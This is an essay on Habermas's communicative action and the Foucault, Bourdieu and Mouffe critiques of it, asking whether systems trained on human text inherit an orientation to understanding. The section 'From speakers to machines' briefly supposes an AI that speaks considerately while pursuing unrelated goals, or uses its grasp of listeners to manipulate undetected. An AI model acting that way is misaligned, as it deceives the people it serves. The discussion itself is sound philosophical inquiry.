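# The claim that all discourse is saturated by power, and what it means for systems trained on human text

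## Habermas's two kinds of talk, and the hope placed in systems trained on language

Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) was a German philosopher and social theorist who argued that everyday conversation contains a standard of reason that speakers can hold one another to. His main work, *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), distinguishes talk that aims at mutual understanding from talk that aims at getting one's way, and treats the first as basic to language. Critics, including readers of Michel Foucault, theorists of democratic conflict and feminist philosophers, reply that this idealizes conversation, because power affects who gets to speak, what counts as a reason and what passes for agreement. The dispute now bears on artificial intelligence because some people hope that a system trained on human language will learn to aim at mutual understanding as well as pick up its vocabulary and grammar.

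Habermas died in Starnberg, Bavaria, on 14 March 2026, at 96. NPR's obituary, *Acclaimed 20th century philosopher Jürgen Habermas dies at 96*, mentions the criticism that his theory of communication ignores imbalances of power. His life makes it unlikely that he was simply naive about power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, he joined the Hitler Youth as a boy, was drafted into the German army in 1944, and was shaken by what he learned from the Nuremberg Trials. His first major book, a 1962 history of public debate in the coffee houses and salons of early modern Europe, already treated that debate as both an ideal and an ideology, since nearly all the participants were educated men of property.

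### One request, told two ways

Anna and Ben are nurses on the same ward. Anna wants Saturday off and asks Ben to take her shift.

Suppose she tells him why. Her brother is moving house, she has nobody else to ask, and she covered for Ben at Easter. She wants the day off, but only if Ben finds the request fair after hearing her reasons. If he replies that he has worked the last three weekends, she has to answer that point or look elsewhere. This is communicative action, in which people coordinate by reaching an understanding that each could accept for reasons. Habermas (1998) explains in *On the Pragmatics of Communication* that people who act this way keep their individual goals, but pursue them only so far as they can fit their plans together on the basis of a shared view of the situation.

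Now suppose Anna treats Ben's "yes" as a result to bring about. She knows he is short of money and offers him fifty euros, or she mentions that she draws up the holiday rota for August. She is acting strategically, treating Ben as a factor to influence towards her own success. Strategic action need not be dishonest, and buyers and sellers do it all day without harm. Habermas tended to describe it as selfish and solitary, but several critics cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy object that people can also act strategically together or for someone else's benefit. The objection seems right, but the distinction still holds.

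Anna might open with the same words in both cases ("Could you take my Saturday?"), but her attitude to Ben's answer differs. Habermas insists that this is a real difference between actions, not just two descriptions of the same action. He thinks the people involved can tell intuitively whether they are influencing someone or coming to an understanding with them, but this claim depends heavily on his qualification "under suitable conditions".

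Habermas sharpens the difference with an idea from the philosopher J. L. Austin. A woman tells a friend that she has given notice at her firm. She can be open about wanting to inform the friend, and she succeeds if the friend understands the statement and accepts it as true. If she also wants to frighten the friend, she can't easily say so, because the fright depends on the friend not seeing it as the purpose. We can therefore test any attempt to influence someone by asking whether it would still work if the speaker stated its aim. This test detects only hidden strategy, however, because Anna's fifty euros and her remark about the rota work even when her aim is open.

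### What a speaker answers for

When Anna gives her reasons, she raises what Habermas calls validity claims, three claims that a hearer can ask her to justify. She claims that her statements are true (her brother really is moving on Saturday), that her request is normatively right (one colleague may properly ask this of another), and that she is sincere (she means it when she promises to return the favour). Maeve Cooke, who edited and introduced Habermas's collection, notes that a speaker normally makes one of the claims explicitly and leaves the other two in the background. Ben can bring any of them forward by refusing on that ground. "He moved last month" contests truth, "you can't keep asking the juniors" contests rightness, and "you said that last time" contests sincerity.

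In the 1970s Habermas's list also included a claim to be intelligible, which he later dropped, according to the translator's introduction to Habermas (2001), a volume of his early lectures and essays. Whether there are exactly three claims is doubtful. A hearer might also reject an utterance because it is too loud or in poor style, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that Habermas's argument for three and only three begs the question. His social theory needs a more modest premise, that a speaker takes on an obligation to give reasons and a hearer who says "yes" takes on an obligation too. If Ben agrees, Anna is entitled to expect him on the ward on Saturday.

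This is why Habermas distinguishes agreement from compliance. Ben may take the shift because he fears for his August holiday, but in Habermas's words this "cannot subjectively count as agreement", because Ben knows he gave in. Habermas assumes here that people notice when somebody has pushed them, and that assumption will matter later.

### What people assume when they argue

Suppose Ben disputes the fairness of the request. Habermas sees three ways to go on: the two can turn to threats and inducements, drop the subject, or argue the point. He reserves the word "discourse" for this kind of argument, in which people suspend judgment on a disputed claim and test it by reasons. Most of his critics use the word far more broadly, for talk and writing in general and the social rules that govern them, which has caused some confusion.

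Anyone who enters into argument, he says, must assume certain things about it, and these are the ideal presuppositions. He took a sample list from the legal theorist Robert Alexy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces:

- Everyone able to speak and act may take part.
- Everyone may question any assertion, introduce any assertion, and express attitudes, desires and needs.
- No coercion, from inside or outside the discussion, may prevent anyone from using these rights.

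On Habermas's account, people who argue must also assume that everyone is sincere and that no force operates except that of the better argument. This is a claim about what arguing means. If Anna said she had convinced Ben on the merits after forbidding him to mention his three weekends, her colleagues would say she hadn't convinced him.

Habermas does not claim that the conditions hold. Cooke's introduction calls them "typically counterfactual" and adds that arguers will as a rule satisfy them only approximately. In his 1971 lectures Habermas called a conversation that would meet them an "ideal speech situation", and the translator's introduction to Habermas stresses that actual discussions usually do not meet them. The model serves as a measure of how far a given consensus falls short. It can serve this purpose even if no conversation ever meets it, provided that it does not itself favour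 one of the parties. His critics dispute that it is neutral in this way.

### Strategy in disguise

Many cases fall between reasoning with Ben and openly buying his Saturday. Habermas calls them concealed strategic action, which is strategic action that passes for communicative action. It takes two forms, which Gross (2010) reconstructs in *Systematically Distorted Communication* from writings across Habermas's career.

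One is manipulation, in which somebody deceives the others. Anna has tickets for a concert and invents the brother's move. Ben believes they are weighing reasons together, but Anna is trying to get him to do what she wants.

The other is systematically distorted communication, which rests on self-deception. Suppose Anna is the senior of the two, and both are proud of a friendship in which nobody keeps count. Whenever Ben hesitates, she laughs and says she knew she could rely on him, and he has now said "yes" eleven times. Nobody has lied. Anna sincerely thinks she is asking, and she would be hurt to hear that he cannot refuse. Their friendship keeps up the appearance of agreement while preventing either of them from testing whether it is real.

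Habermas worked out this idea in a 1974 essay on families, where the pressure to appear united is strong. The translator's introduction to Habermas lists some of the ways relatives protect a "pseudo-consensus", such as interrupting, breaking off the conversation, or restating a disagreement as though it were agreement. Habermas argued that a family becomes less able to solve its problems as its potential for conflict rises, and that this potential depends on how its members share power. He allowed that a "healthy" distribution of power could still be unequal.

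Gross extends the idea from families to whole societies. His cases are Nazi language, sexist language and the influence of drug-company promotion on doctors' prescribing. The most telling case comes from the diarist Victor Klemperer, who fled Dresden near the end of the war and befriended a pharmacist. She opposed the war and did not like Hitler, but after an air raid, under no pressure, she remarked that it was "a Jewish war after all". She believed she was voicing her own conviction, though she had never knowingly met a Jew. Gross cautions that such cases help to refine a theory but cannot test it decisively or show how common the phenomenon is.

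Even so, they raise a problem within Habermas's own theory. Victims of systematic distortion by definition do not see it, so neither the pharmacist nor Anna could have told by intuition which kind of talk she was engaged in. Gross adds that Habermas virtually ignored the subject in his later work, although communicative action cannot operate while the distortion lasts. This is a gap in the theory if distortion is rare, but if it is the normal condition of unequal societies, the talk that Habermas calls basic may seldom occur.

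Habermas never described real talk as pure. In a 1976 essay that opens the English collection *Communication and the Evolution of Society*, he put full agreement at one end of a scale, and misunderstanding, untruthfulness and hidden or open discord at the other. He wrote that the "typical states are in the gray areas in between", and that if full agreement were normal, nobody would need a theory of how people bring it about. Keane (1984), a hostile reader, accepts in *Elements of a Radical Theory of Public Life* that Habermas is well aware of organized lying and concealed discord. He objects instead that Habermas then analyses existing communication as if the people in it were already competent to speak freely and as equals.

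Habermas claimed that strategic uses of language depend on communicative use, but not the reverse. On this view, a lie works only because hearers ordinarily take what people say as honest and open to question. He assumed this in the 1976 essay and later argued for it, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most commentators think the argument fails.

### From speakers to machines

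Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, first learn by predicting the next piece of text across a very large body of writing, most of it by people. If Habermas is right about language, that training might give them more than fluency. The inheritance claim, as it is convenient to call this hope, has three steps:

1. Language is built for understanding. In Habermas's words, "Reaching understanding is the inherent telos of human language", a telos being a built-in end.
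2. A system that masters language therefore masters the orientation to understanding that belongs to it, including the practice of giving reasons and answering for them.
3. So the goals of such a system are not arbitrary: it starts out inclined towards understanding the people it deals with.

The opposing view, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If so, a highly capable system might talk like a considerate colleague while pursuing a goal that has nothing to do with its listeners.

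Only the first step of the argument comes from Habermas, who was writing about people, and it is hard to extend to a machine's goals. Habermas distinguishes a minimal sense of "understanding", in which two people take an expression the same way, from a maximal one, in which they also agree that the utterance is right by norms both recognize. Skill with language shows understanding in the minimal sense, but the hope depends on something close to the maximal one. His reasons for calling the presuppositions of speech unavoidable also concern creatures who have no other way of holding a society together, and a language model is not obviously in that position. Lying also takes skill with language. To make up a story about her brother's removal van, Anna needs to grasp what Ben will accept as a good reason, just as she would to persuade him honestly.

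A weaker version of the hope survives these points. A model might learn what counts as a good reason or a fair request, and engineers could then build on that knowledge, whether or not the model is already disposed to act on it. A similar idea underlies *The Ideal Speech Situation as a Tool for AI Ethical Reflection*, a post by the user kenneth myers on LessWrong, an internet forum where the dangers of advanced AI are a major topic. The post addresses alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on aims that people would endorse. Myers suggests that a model should judge its own contributions against the ideal speech situation, which requires equal voice, sincerity, freedom from coercion and a search for reasoned agreement, instead of following rules imposed from outside. The model would need ways to measure its own good faith and assess different kinds of justification, and enough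 sense of context to relax the standard when a matter is urgent.

The case for trying this with language models is that they already form implicit "value models" from the human texts they learn from and can anticipate how a listener will react. A model could therefore check whether a reply would seem manipulative before giving it. The same ability would help a manipulator avoid detection, which the post does not address. The post offers no experiment and, by its own account, no concrete solution, so it is evidence that people hold this hope but not that the hope is sound. Its author acknowledges that equal voice is hard to reconcile with the power a capable AI would have over the people it talks to, and that "AI trained on human discussions will internalize both values and biases".

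That caveat implies that bias is mixed into human discussion and that careful designers might be able to remove it. Habermas's critics doubt that anything would be left if they did. These critics share the saturation claim, that no discourse is free of power. Foucault, for one, found power at work in every human relation, including conversation. Anna's request is honest, but she is the senior nurse, and asking comes easily to her. On that ward, a brother's house move sounds like a reason and Ben's wish to spend Saturday in bed sounds like an excuse, though neither Anna nor Ben decided that it should be so. Habermas replies that anyone who argues for the saturation claim already relies on the standards it calls into question. But if the critics are right, the inheritance claim fails at its first step, because understanding is only one use of language and not its overall purpose. A system trained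 on the written record would then have learned who may ask and who is expected to say yes as fluently as it learned how people reach understanding.

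## Foucault and Bourdieu: power in every relation, including conversation

Michel Foucault (1926–1984) was a French philosopher and historian who wrote about asylums, hospitals, prisons and sexuality. He came in stages to the claim that power runs through every human relation. In 1970 he described how societies control and limit speech. A few years later he argued that power and knowledge produce each other, often by getting people to speak. In the 1980s he defined power so broadly that it included ordinary conversation, but he condemned only one form of it, domination. His best-known critics were responding mainly to his earlier work, which affects how much of their criticism still holds.

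### How a society rations talk

Foucault (1972) supposes that every society controls, selects and redistributes discourse to contain its dangers. He proposed this in his inaugural lecture of 2 December 1970, published in English as *The Discourse on Language*. By "discourse" he means speech and writing in general.

The most obvious control on discourse is prohibition. Some topics are forbidden, some things may be said only on certain occasions, and some topics are reserved for particular speakers. Foucault finds these rules tightest around politics and sexuality. He suspects that these subjects exert their power most strongly in discussion, though people like to think that open discussion calms them down.

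Another control divides the sane from the mad. In medieval Europe a madman's word could not serve as evidence or authenticate a contract, though people sometimes credited him with seeing what the wise had missed. Either way, nobody listened to what he said, and according to Foucault, no doctor thought of doing so before the end of the eighteenth century. Foucault doubts that the division vanished once doctors did listen, because the patient still speaks as a patient, to someone whose profession entitles him to interpret the words.

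Foucault then adds the division between true and false, a step he admits is "perhaps a little risky". He grants that institutions do not make a true proposition true. He is interested in the will to truth, meaning what a society tries to find out, what methods it uses, and whom it equips to do the work. Around 1600, particularly in England, inquirers came to prefer observing and verifying over reading and commenting, and they valued knowledge they could use in navigation or mining. Schools, publishers, libraries and laboratories sustain such preferences, which also put pressure on other kinds of discourse. Penal law, for example, once rested on a theory of right, but from the nineteenth century people looked for its justification in sociology, medicine and psychiatry.

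A handover on Anna and Ben's ward could serve as a small example. Ben says that the patient in bed four isn't right today, but he has no reading to point to, so nobody writes it down. An hour later the patient's blood pressure drops, and that goes in the chart. Nobody silenced Ben, and the chart is accurate, but it only has columns for truths that can be measured.

The first two controls clearly violate the rules that Habermas took from Alexy, so he can treat them as ways in which real talk falls short. The will to truth is harder for him to treat this way because it affects people who are following the rules, by settling beforehand which assertions will sound like contributions. Still, anyone who wants a column for Ben's remark can appeal to the rule that lets Ben make it. The lecture gives a reason to doubt that people ever meet the ideal presuppositions, but leaves open whether they are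 the wrong ones.

### The confession

On Habermas's account a hearer can challenge a speaker's sincerity, but Foucault's history of the confession concerns people whose sincerity was not in doubt.

In *The History of Sexuality*, Foucault (1976) disputes the common belief that nineteenth-century society suppressed talk about sex. He finds that doctors, teachers and psychiatrists got people to talk about it more than ever through confession, which had long been part of religious penance. From the Reformation on, confession spread to dealings between children and parents, students and teachers, patients and psychiatrists, and offenders and experts. The questioners asked about the act and also about the thoughts, obsessions, images and pleasures that surrounded it. What penitents told their priests had usually gone unrecorded, but medical writers such as Richard von Krafft-Ebing and Havelock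 Ellis collected and classified the answers.

Foucault describes how confession, a religious rite, came to pass for a scientific procedure. Doctors combined it with examination, using the patient's life story alongside symptoms, questionnaires and hypnosis. They supposed that sex could cause almost any illness, from children's bad habits to strokes in old people, which gave them a reason to ask about everything. They held that sexuality is hidden even from the person who has it, so a patient could not simply report it. They therefore took over the interpretation, believing that the truth was incomplete in the speaker and became complete only when the listener deciphered it. Finally, they regarded confessing as a cure.

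Suppose a patient in such a consulting room in 1890 tells the truth as well as he can. Nobody threatens him, and he may go home relieved. He passes Habermas's test of sincerity, but the doctor's questions have determined what he can be sincere about. Foucault locates the domination in the one "who listens and says nothing". If the patient rejects the doctor's interpretation, the doctor can discount the rejection, because on the doctor's theory the patient is the person least able to know the truth about himself. Ben could answer Anna with "he moved last month" and she would have to take the objection into account, but the patient's objections never have that standing, however long he talks.

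The arrangement reinforces itself. Patients speak because of the doctor's position, and what they say goes into casebooks, from which doctors draw classifications of the normal and the pathological. The next doctor gets questions and authority from these classifications, and in time patients use them to describe themselves. Foucault calls this "knowledge-power" and stresses that it does more than forbid. Its mechanisms "produce knowledge, multiply discourse, induce pleasure, and generate power".

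Habermas might class the patient's talk, like the pharmacist's remark about the war, as systematically distorted communication. Foucault would reject the word "distorted" because he thinks the procedures of questioning and interpreting formed sexuality itself, so the doctors' idea of it was not a picture of something that ideology had distorted. If he is right, there may be no undistorted version for better conversation to recover or for distortion to be measured against.

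It is less clear how widely this argument applies. Foucault wrote that "Western man has become a confessing animal", a line that Teti, in *Confession and Avowal in Foucault's early work, 1954-1972*, calls one of his most misunderstood claims. But his evidence comes from settings with a professional listener, a fixed order of questions and a file. A nurse explaining why she needs Saturday off is in a different position. Confession shows that a conversation can be sincere and involve no threats and still not be free. Foucault needed a further argument to show that power is present in every conversation, and he gave it only when he explained what he meant by power.

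### Acting on what others do

In *The Subject and Power*, Foucault (1982) distinguishes capacity, communication and power relations. Capacity is the ability to use, change or destroy things. Communication passes information through language or other signs. A power relation is an action upon the actions of other people.

He had explained the difference two years earlier to Michael Bess, a Berkeley history graduate student, in an interview published in full as Foucault and Bess (1988), *Power, Moral Values, and the Intellectual*. If Foucault simply smashes Bess's tape recorder on the floor, he uses a physical capacity but not power. If he smashes it to intimidate Bess, or to stop him from repeating what he has heard, he exercises power because he is shaping what Bess will do. Remarking that the weather is nice is not an exercise of power, and neither, strictly, is dragging Bess across the room,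 which is only force.

Foucault writes that people exercise power only over free subjects, because power, unlike force on a body, needs a person who could do something else. By his account, slavery is not a power relation when the man is in chains. Foucault plays on the French verb *conduire*, to lead, and its reflexive form *se conduire*, to behave. To exercise power is to conduct other people's conduct, which one may do by tempting, helping or making things awkward as well as by threatening.

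Foucault distinguishes communication from power, but he adds that the three kinds of relation "always overlap one another" and serve as means to one another. His example is a school, where lessons, questions, orders and marks are communication, while timetables, surveillance, rewards and ranks are power. Pupils acquire abilities through both. In a footnote he reads Habermas's distinction between domination, communication and purposeful activity the same way, as three "transcendentals" rather than three domains.

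Communication also has effects of power simply because it informs. Before Anna spoke, Ben had planned football and a lie-in for Saturday. Now he also knows that a colleague has a van to load and nobody else to ask. Anna told him nothing false and didn't pressure him, but she changed the field in which he decides, which is what Foucault means by acting on someone's actions.

This definition supports the saturation claim but weakens it as an objection to Habermas. If honest persuasion counts as power, then no conversation is free of power, and Habermas has little reason to deny the claim. He said that changing people's conduct by reasons differs from changing it by threats, not that reasons leave conduct unchanged, and nothing in Foucault's definition rules that out. The claim counts against Habermas only if the power in question is of a kind that spoils agreement. Foucault does say that a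 society without power relations "can only be an abstraction", but he adds that this doesn't make the existing ones necessary or impossible to undermine.

### Where words get their force

Foucault lists the differences that allow some people to act on others: legal status, privilege, wealth, know-how, and command of a language. The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu (1930–2002), his colleague at the Collège de France in the early 1980s, based a theory of speech on such differences. In the essays published in English as *Language and Symbolic Power*, he argued that words get their force from the speaker's recognized position.

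Bourdieu argued against J. L. Austin, who had pointed out that some utterances do things instead of reporting them. A woman appointed by a ship's owners can name it by breaking a bottle on the hull and saying "I name this ship", but a passer-by who does the same names nothing. Austin treated the appointment as one of several conditions for the words to work. Bourdieu thought it was the source of their power, because authority comes to language from outside. His symbol for this was the sceptre that speakers hold in Homer's assemblies. He criticized Habermas for the same reason, saying that he looked in speech itself for a force that comes from the institution behind the speaker.

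The hearers have to play their part, and on Bourdieu's account they seldom notice doing so. They have learned since childhood which accents, titles and manners deserve attention, and they experience the effect as a quality of the speaker, who sounds as if she knows what she's talking about. If a student nurse in her first week asked for Ben's Saturday in Anna's words, and for the same reason, that her brother was moving house, the request would sound cheeky.

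Bourdieu's argument is strongest for namings, orders and court sentences, where the speaker's position alone gives the words their force. It is weaker for assertions. A speaker's title may decide whether anybody believes a statement before checking it, but it can't make the statement true, and sometimes people check. Habermas can also answer that anybody who asks "who are you to tell me that?" is contesting the speaker's claim to normative rightness. Bourdieu would reply that the people with the least standing are the least likely to ask, and that the question sounds impertinent when they do. At that point the two disagree less about how language works than about how often people make the challenge and what happens to those who make it.

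### As little domination as possible

Neither the definition of power nor Bourdieu's sociology provides a way to decide which relations to object to. Foucault came closest to an answer in an interview on 20 January 1984, five months before he died. The posthumous collection *Ethics* (Foucault, 1997) reprints it as "The Ethics of the Concern of the Self as a Practice of Freedom".

Foucault's interviewers suggested that where communication becomes highly transparent, the pursuit of truth might become more independent of power. Foucault guessed that they had Habermas in mind. He said that he was quite interested in Habermas's work and tended to agree with it rather more than Habermas agreed with his. But he said it was utopian to imagine a state of communication in which truth could circulate without constraint or coercion. He thought this idea wrongly treats power relations as something bad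 that people must break free of. He thought it better to look for the laws, techniques of management and personal ethic that would let people play these games of power "with as little domination as possible".

Foucault distinguished three levels of power. At one end are strategic games between free people, in which each tries to steer the others and avoid being steered. (He uses "strategic" much more broadly than Habermas does.) At the other end are states of domination, in which an individual or group has fixed the power relation in place so that the others can hardly reverse it. Between them are techniques of government, which include the ways people run institutions and households. He thought these techniques deserved close study because people establish and maintain domination largely through them.

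Foucault distinguishes mobile power relations, which can be reversed, from domination. In a mobile relation, a young interviewer may at first feel intimidated by an older man, and half an hour later the older man may feel intimidated by the interviewer's youth. In the conventional marriage of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, a wife could deceive her husband, pilfer his money or refuse him sex, but these acts never reversed the situation, so Foucault still calls it domination. He sees nothing wrong with a teacher who knows more than a pupil telling the pupil what to do, but he thinks it is wrong to subject a child to "arbitrary and unnecessary authority".

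Anna and Ben could fall anywhere along this range. If Ben can ask the next favour and Anna will feel bound by it, they are playing a game that either may win. If she draws up the rota and he has said "yes" eleven times, he can still call in sick, grumble in the canteen or swap with someone behind her back. Like the wife's pilfering, these acts relieve him without changing the relationship.

Foucault is just as careful about truth. He tells the interviewers that to treat the pursuit of truth as concealed power would be "a horrible exaggeration". Psychiatry developed alongside confinement and other practices of power, but that history neither undermines nor supports its scientific validity. Mathematics also has institutions that teach it, organize consensus and reward good work, and they don't make its proofs less valid. Showing that power helped produce a statement does not refute it, though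 much loose talk about power, some of it by people who cite Foucault, assumes that it does.

Foucault's criticism of Habermas as "utopian" is only partly fair, because Habermas uses the ideal presuppositions as a measure and didn't expect the state of affairs they describe to come about. Foucault's stronger point is about which standard to use. He judges a relation by whether people can reverse it, much more than by the quality of the reasons they give each other.

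### By what standard?

In the early 1980s three philosophers complained that Foucault condemned without saying on what grounds. Nancy Fraser made the complaint most directly in her essay "Foucault on Modern Power". She praised him for seeing how power works in everyday practices, but objected that he used the word "power" for things that differ greatly in how bad they are. She argued that a critic of society has to tell "acceptable from unacceptable forms of power", and found nothing in his books that would help. She asked why, on his account, anyone should resist domination instead of submitting to it. Charles Taylor called Foucault's position incoherent. Habermas accused him of "arbitrary partisanship" and coined the term "cryptonormative" for a theory that relies on unacknowledged values. Separately, he charged Foucault with contradicting himself.

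Freyenhagen (2026), in *A minimum of domination*, finds five complaints tangled up in this charge of hidden norms:

- Foucault claims to be neutral, and yet his writing plainly condemns.
- He needs a common measure for comparing one set of practices with another.
- He must hold some values of his own, but readers find few traces of them, or none.
- Bringing evils to light does not amount to stating those values.
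- Whatever values he holds need a philosophical foundation.

Freyenhagen replies that Foucault stated his standard openly, which was to keep domination to a minimum. He thinks readers missed it because they were looking for a positive ideal and a justification for it, whereas Foucault names an evil to reduce and offers no picture of the good society. Freyenhagen holds that people can recognize and fight an evil without such a picture. That seems right, since a doctor can treat pain without a theory of the good life.

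The reply refutes the complaint that the late Foucault hid his values. The 1984 statement is explicit, and in 1980 he had already told Bess that "the freedom of others" is the only ethics one can have about the exercise of power. But Fraser's essay appeared in 1981, before the 1984 interview, and by then only excerpts of the conversation with Bess had been published, in a student newspaper. The standard is much harder to find in the books available to the critics. Paul Rabinow, who edited *Ethics*, reports that Foucault told his audience in 1975–76 that he had been describing power on the model of war and that the model was inadequate. On that model, power has no limit of its own and is exercised only to win, so nobody could use the model to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable uses of power, as Fraser said. In 1984 Foucault doubted that he had been clear when he first took up the subject.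 Freyenhagen suggests that the same orientation goes back to Foucault's work of 1961, but he offers this as a way to read the books and says that he cannot demonstrate it in an article.

Freyenhagen has to reconstruct Foucault's view to meet the demand for a common measure, because Foucault's remarks point in two directions. The example of the slave in chains suggests that domination is different from power, since the slave has no freedom left. The example of the wife with her tricks suggests that domination is the far end of a scale of power relations. Freyenhagen finds the texts inconclusive and chooses the scale as the more coherent view. On his reading, power relations become worse as people lose the possibility of resisting and of reversing roles. Domination is an evil but not an absolute one, so it may be right to restrain a violent man to protect someone else.

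This scale ranks the marriage of 1850 below the marriage of today, but it leaves hard cases. Freyenhagen notes that a modern couple may find it easy to separate while their roles inside the marriage stay fairly rigid. The scale gives no way to decide whether that is better or worse than a marriage with flexible roles that neither can leave. Parents and small children are a more serious difficulty. A three-year-old can't swap places with her mother and can't leave, yet Foucault saw nothing wrong in steering a child, and assured Bess that no child of his would scribble on the walls. He condemned a teacher's authority when it was arbitrary and unnecessary, which is a standard other than reversibility. To call an exercise of authority unnecessary is to say that nobody could give a good reason for it. Somebody then has to judge the reasons, and Habermas asks who may take part in judging them.

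Freyenhagen rejects the demand for a foundation. He argues that Foucault did not want to be an intellectual who tells other people what to do, because that role is itself a position of power, and that philosophers who insist on foundations assume a view of philosophy that Foucault was questioning. He adds that the aim of minimizing domination may be less Foucault's own than part of how modern people in general already think. This may be enough for readers who think that way. A patriarch who believes that God has settled the order of the household does not, and Foucault has little to say to him. Foucault told Bess that nobody can define in advance the acceptable conditions for exercising power, because these result from a society's relations of force and what its people will tolerate.

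Freyenhagen's most original point is his distinction between effects of domination and states of domination. A prisoner in irons is in the same position whatever he believes, but many other relations stay fixed partly because people believe that nothing can change. Foucault's book on the prison opens with the public torture and execution of Damiens in 1757, then gives the timetable of a Paris prison from some eighty years later. Foucault argued that the milder regime intervenes more. It reaches more people, and it tries to form the offender's character instead of avenging his act, until he partly supervises himself. This explains why Foucault gave less attention to open cruelty, which anybody can see, than to power that people no longer notice.

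Ben may be a mild case. He has stopped considering whether to refuse, which is much of why he can't. By Foucault's standard, a friend of his should look at whether Anna ever returns the favours. But suppose the friend raises this, and both Ben and Anna deny that it is domination. Anna points out that Ben could always have said no, and Ben agrees. The friend can't settle this by saying that domination is an evil, because neither of them disputes that. She has to show them the eleven Saturdays and persuade them that the pattern means what she thinks it means, and they have to be able to answer her. Freyenhagen establishes that Foucault had a standard and stated it. Applying it to people who see their own situation differently still takes an argument, and Foucault did not say what would make that argument fair.

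## Mouffe: every consensus excludes someone

Habermas's ideal presuppositions are the conditions that would make the friend's argument with Anna and Ben fair, though Foucault thought it utopian to expect a conversation to meet them. The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe (born 1943) holds that no conversation could meet them even in principle, because the obstacles Habermas wants to remove are also what allow people to talk to one another at all.

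Mouffe argues against deliberative democracy, the view that laws are legitimate when they result from free public reasoning among equals. Like its advocates, she dislikes the older "aggregative" model, in which parties compete for votes and elections add up people's preferences. Mouffe (1999), in *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism*, considers Habermas's version the most sophisticated and takes its rules from the philosopher Seyla Benhabib, one of his followers. These rules largely match the ideal presuppositions but add two: everyone may challenge the agenda, the rules and the way others apply them, and nobody may shut out a group that can show the decision affects it. The closer a discussion comes to meeting these rules, the more its result counts as a "rational consensus" rather than a "mere agreement".

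Habermas thinks that people can settle basic questions of justice by reasons that everyone affected could accept. He exempts questions about what makes a life good, which depend on a community's own values, and disputes over money between interest groups, which may require compromise.

### The argument from power

Mouffe's case against him has four steps:

1. Power makes people and groups what they are. It does not merely pass between parties who were already there.
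2. Every social order therefore settles things one way when they could have gone another, and it bears traces of what it shut out.
3. A consensus is such an order, and so is a consensus about how to discuss things.
4. No consensus, then, can include everyone and rest on reasons alone.

She worked out the opening step with the Argentine theorist Ernesto Laclau in *Hegemony and Socialist Strategy* (1985). In their phrase, "social objectivity is constituted through acts of power", where social objectivity means the arrangements that people treat as plain facts. On Anna's ward, for example, people treat it as a plain fact that she is senior and Ben is junior. Somebody once drew up the grades, the pay scale and the rules for the rota, and Anna and Ben now see themselves and each other in those terms. Mouffe calls such an order hegemony when people take it for natural or neutral.

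Mouffe thinks the obstacles to Habermas's ideal of discussion are ontological, meaning that they are part of what discussion is. She reports that Habermas and his followers expect obstacles too, but regard them as empirical. So she already knows the obvious reply, which also applies to Foucault's charge of utopianism, that the ideal is a standard for judging discussions rather than a prediction that they will meet it.

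In *The Democratic Paradox*, Mouffe (2000) adds that a perfectly realized pluralist democracy is a "self-refuting ideal", because reconciling everyone would leave no pluralism. She thinks that even aiming at this state does harm, because people who believe they are close to it will regard the remaining dissenters as unreasonable. This is a good objection to any society that considers its arguments finished, but a weaker one to Habermas's ideal presuppositions, which describe the conditions of arguing and give everyone a permanent right to reopen the question.

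The argument from power also has a gap. When the ward adopts twelve-hour shifts, it rules out eight-hour shifts, but it doesn't necessarily exclude the nurse who preferred them. She may have made her case, lost, and found the procedure fair. Mouffe (2000) writes in a longer paper, *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism*, that closing a deliberation "excludes other possibilities", which is true of every decision. But excluding a possibility doesn't always mean excluding a person, so the conclusion that someone is always left out needs further argument.

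Mouffe's best case for the claim that every consensus excludes someone comes from the American philosopher Stanley Cavell. John Rawls had held that people who resent an institution must be ready to show why it is unjust or how others have injured them. If they cannot, the rest may end the conversation with a clear conscience. Cavell asks about people who have been outside the conversation from the start, such as Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband treats her as a charming child, and respectable opinion sees nothing wrong with that. No rule forbids her to complain, but in the terms that everyone around her accepts, she has no complaint. Her example shows that a moral consensus can exclude someone even when everyone follows the rules, but one marriage can't show that every consensus does. For that broader claim, Mouffe relies on Wittgenstein and Schmitt.

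### Wittgenstein and the end of reasons

Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951) argued in his later work that people can agree in their opinions only if they already use words alike and make many of the same judgments. They learn to do so by living in a shared way, which he called a form of life. Two people may both define "fair" as "treating like cases alike" and still never agree on which cases are alike. Wittgenstein also saw a rule as an abridgment of a practice, so nobody can write one down and apply it without relying on some existing practice. Mouffe applies both ideas to rules of discussion.

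If a ward meeting gives everyone an "equal voice", somebody still has to judge whether a joke is a contribution, whether silence means consent, and whether a nurse in tears is making a point or holding things up. People who grew up with the local habits will find these rulings neutral, but a newcomer may not. Mouffe concludes that procedures always carry ethical commitments, and that Habermas therefore cannot separate moral questions, which he thinks reason can settle for everybody, from questions about how a particular community wants to live.

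This is also her strongest answer to the point about measures and forecasts. Wittgenstein compares the search for perfect conditions to walking on ice. The ice has no friction, so conditions are in a sense ideal, but we cannot walk without friction. A physicist can ignore friction in a calculation and add it back later. Mouffe thinks Habermas cannot do the same with forms of life, because without them nobody in a conversation would understand anybody else. The comparison is persuasive that conversation needs shared habits, but it doesn't follow that every shared habit favours somebody. Speakers of a language need a common word for Saturday, and that word gives neither Anna nor Ben an advantage.

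Mouffe also draws on Wittgenstein to explain how people change their minds. He imagines two people with irreconcilable principles who call each other fools. He says he would give the other man reasons, but "how far do they go? At the end of reasons comes persuasion." Mouffe infers that coming over to a political opponent's view resembles conversion, and she compares it to the historian Thomas Kuhn's account of how scientists move to a new theory. For example, a man who comes to see housework as work now counts as reasons things he used to think irrelevant, though he has learned no new facts about housework. Still, reasons may be part of what converted him. Kuhn later insisted that scientists have good reasons for changing theories, such as accuracy and simplicity, though these do not dictate the choice.

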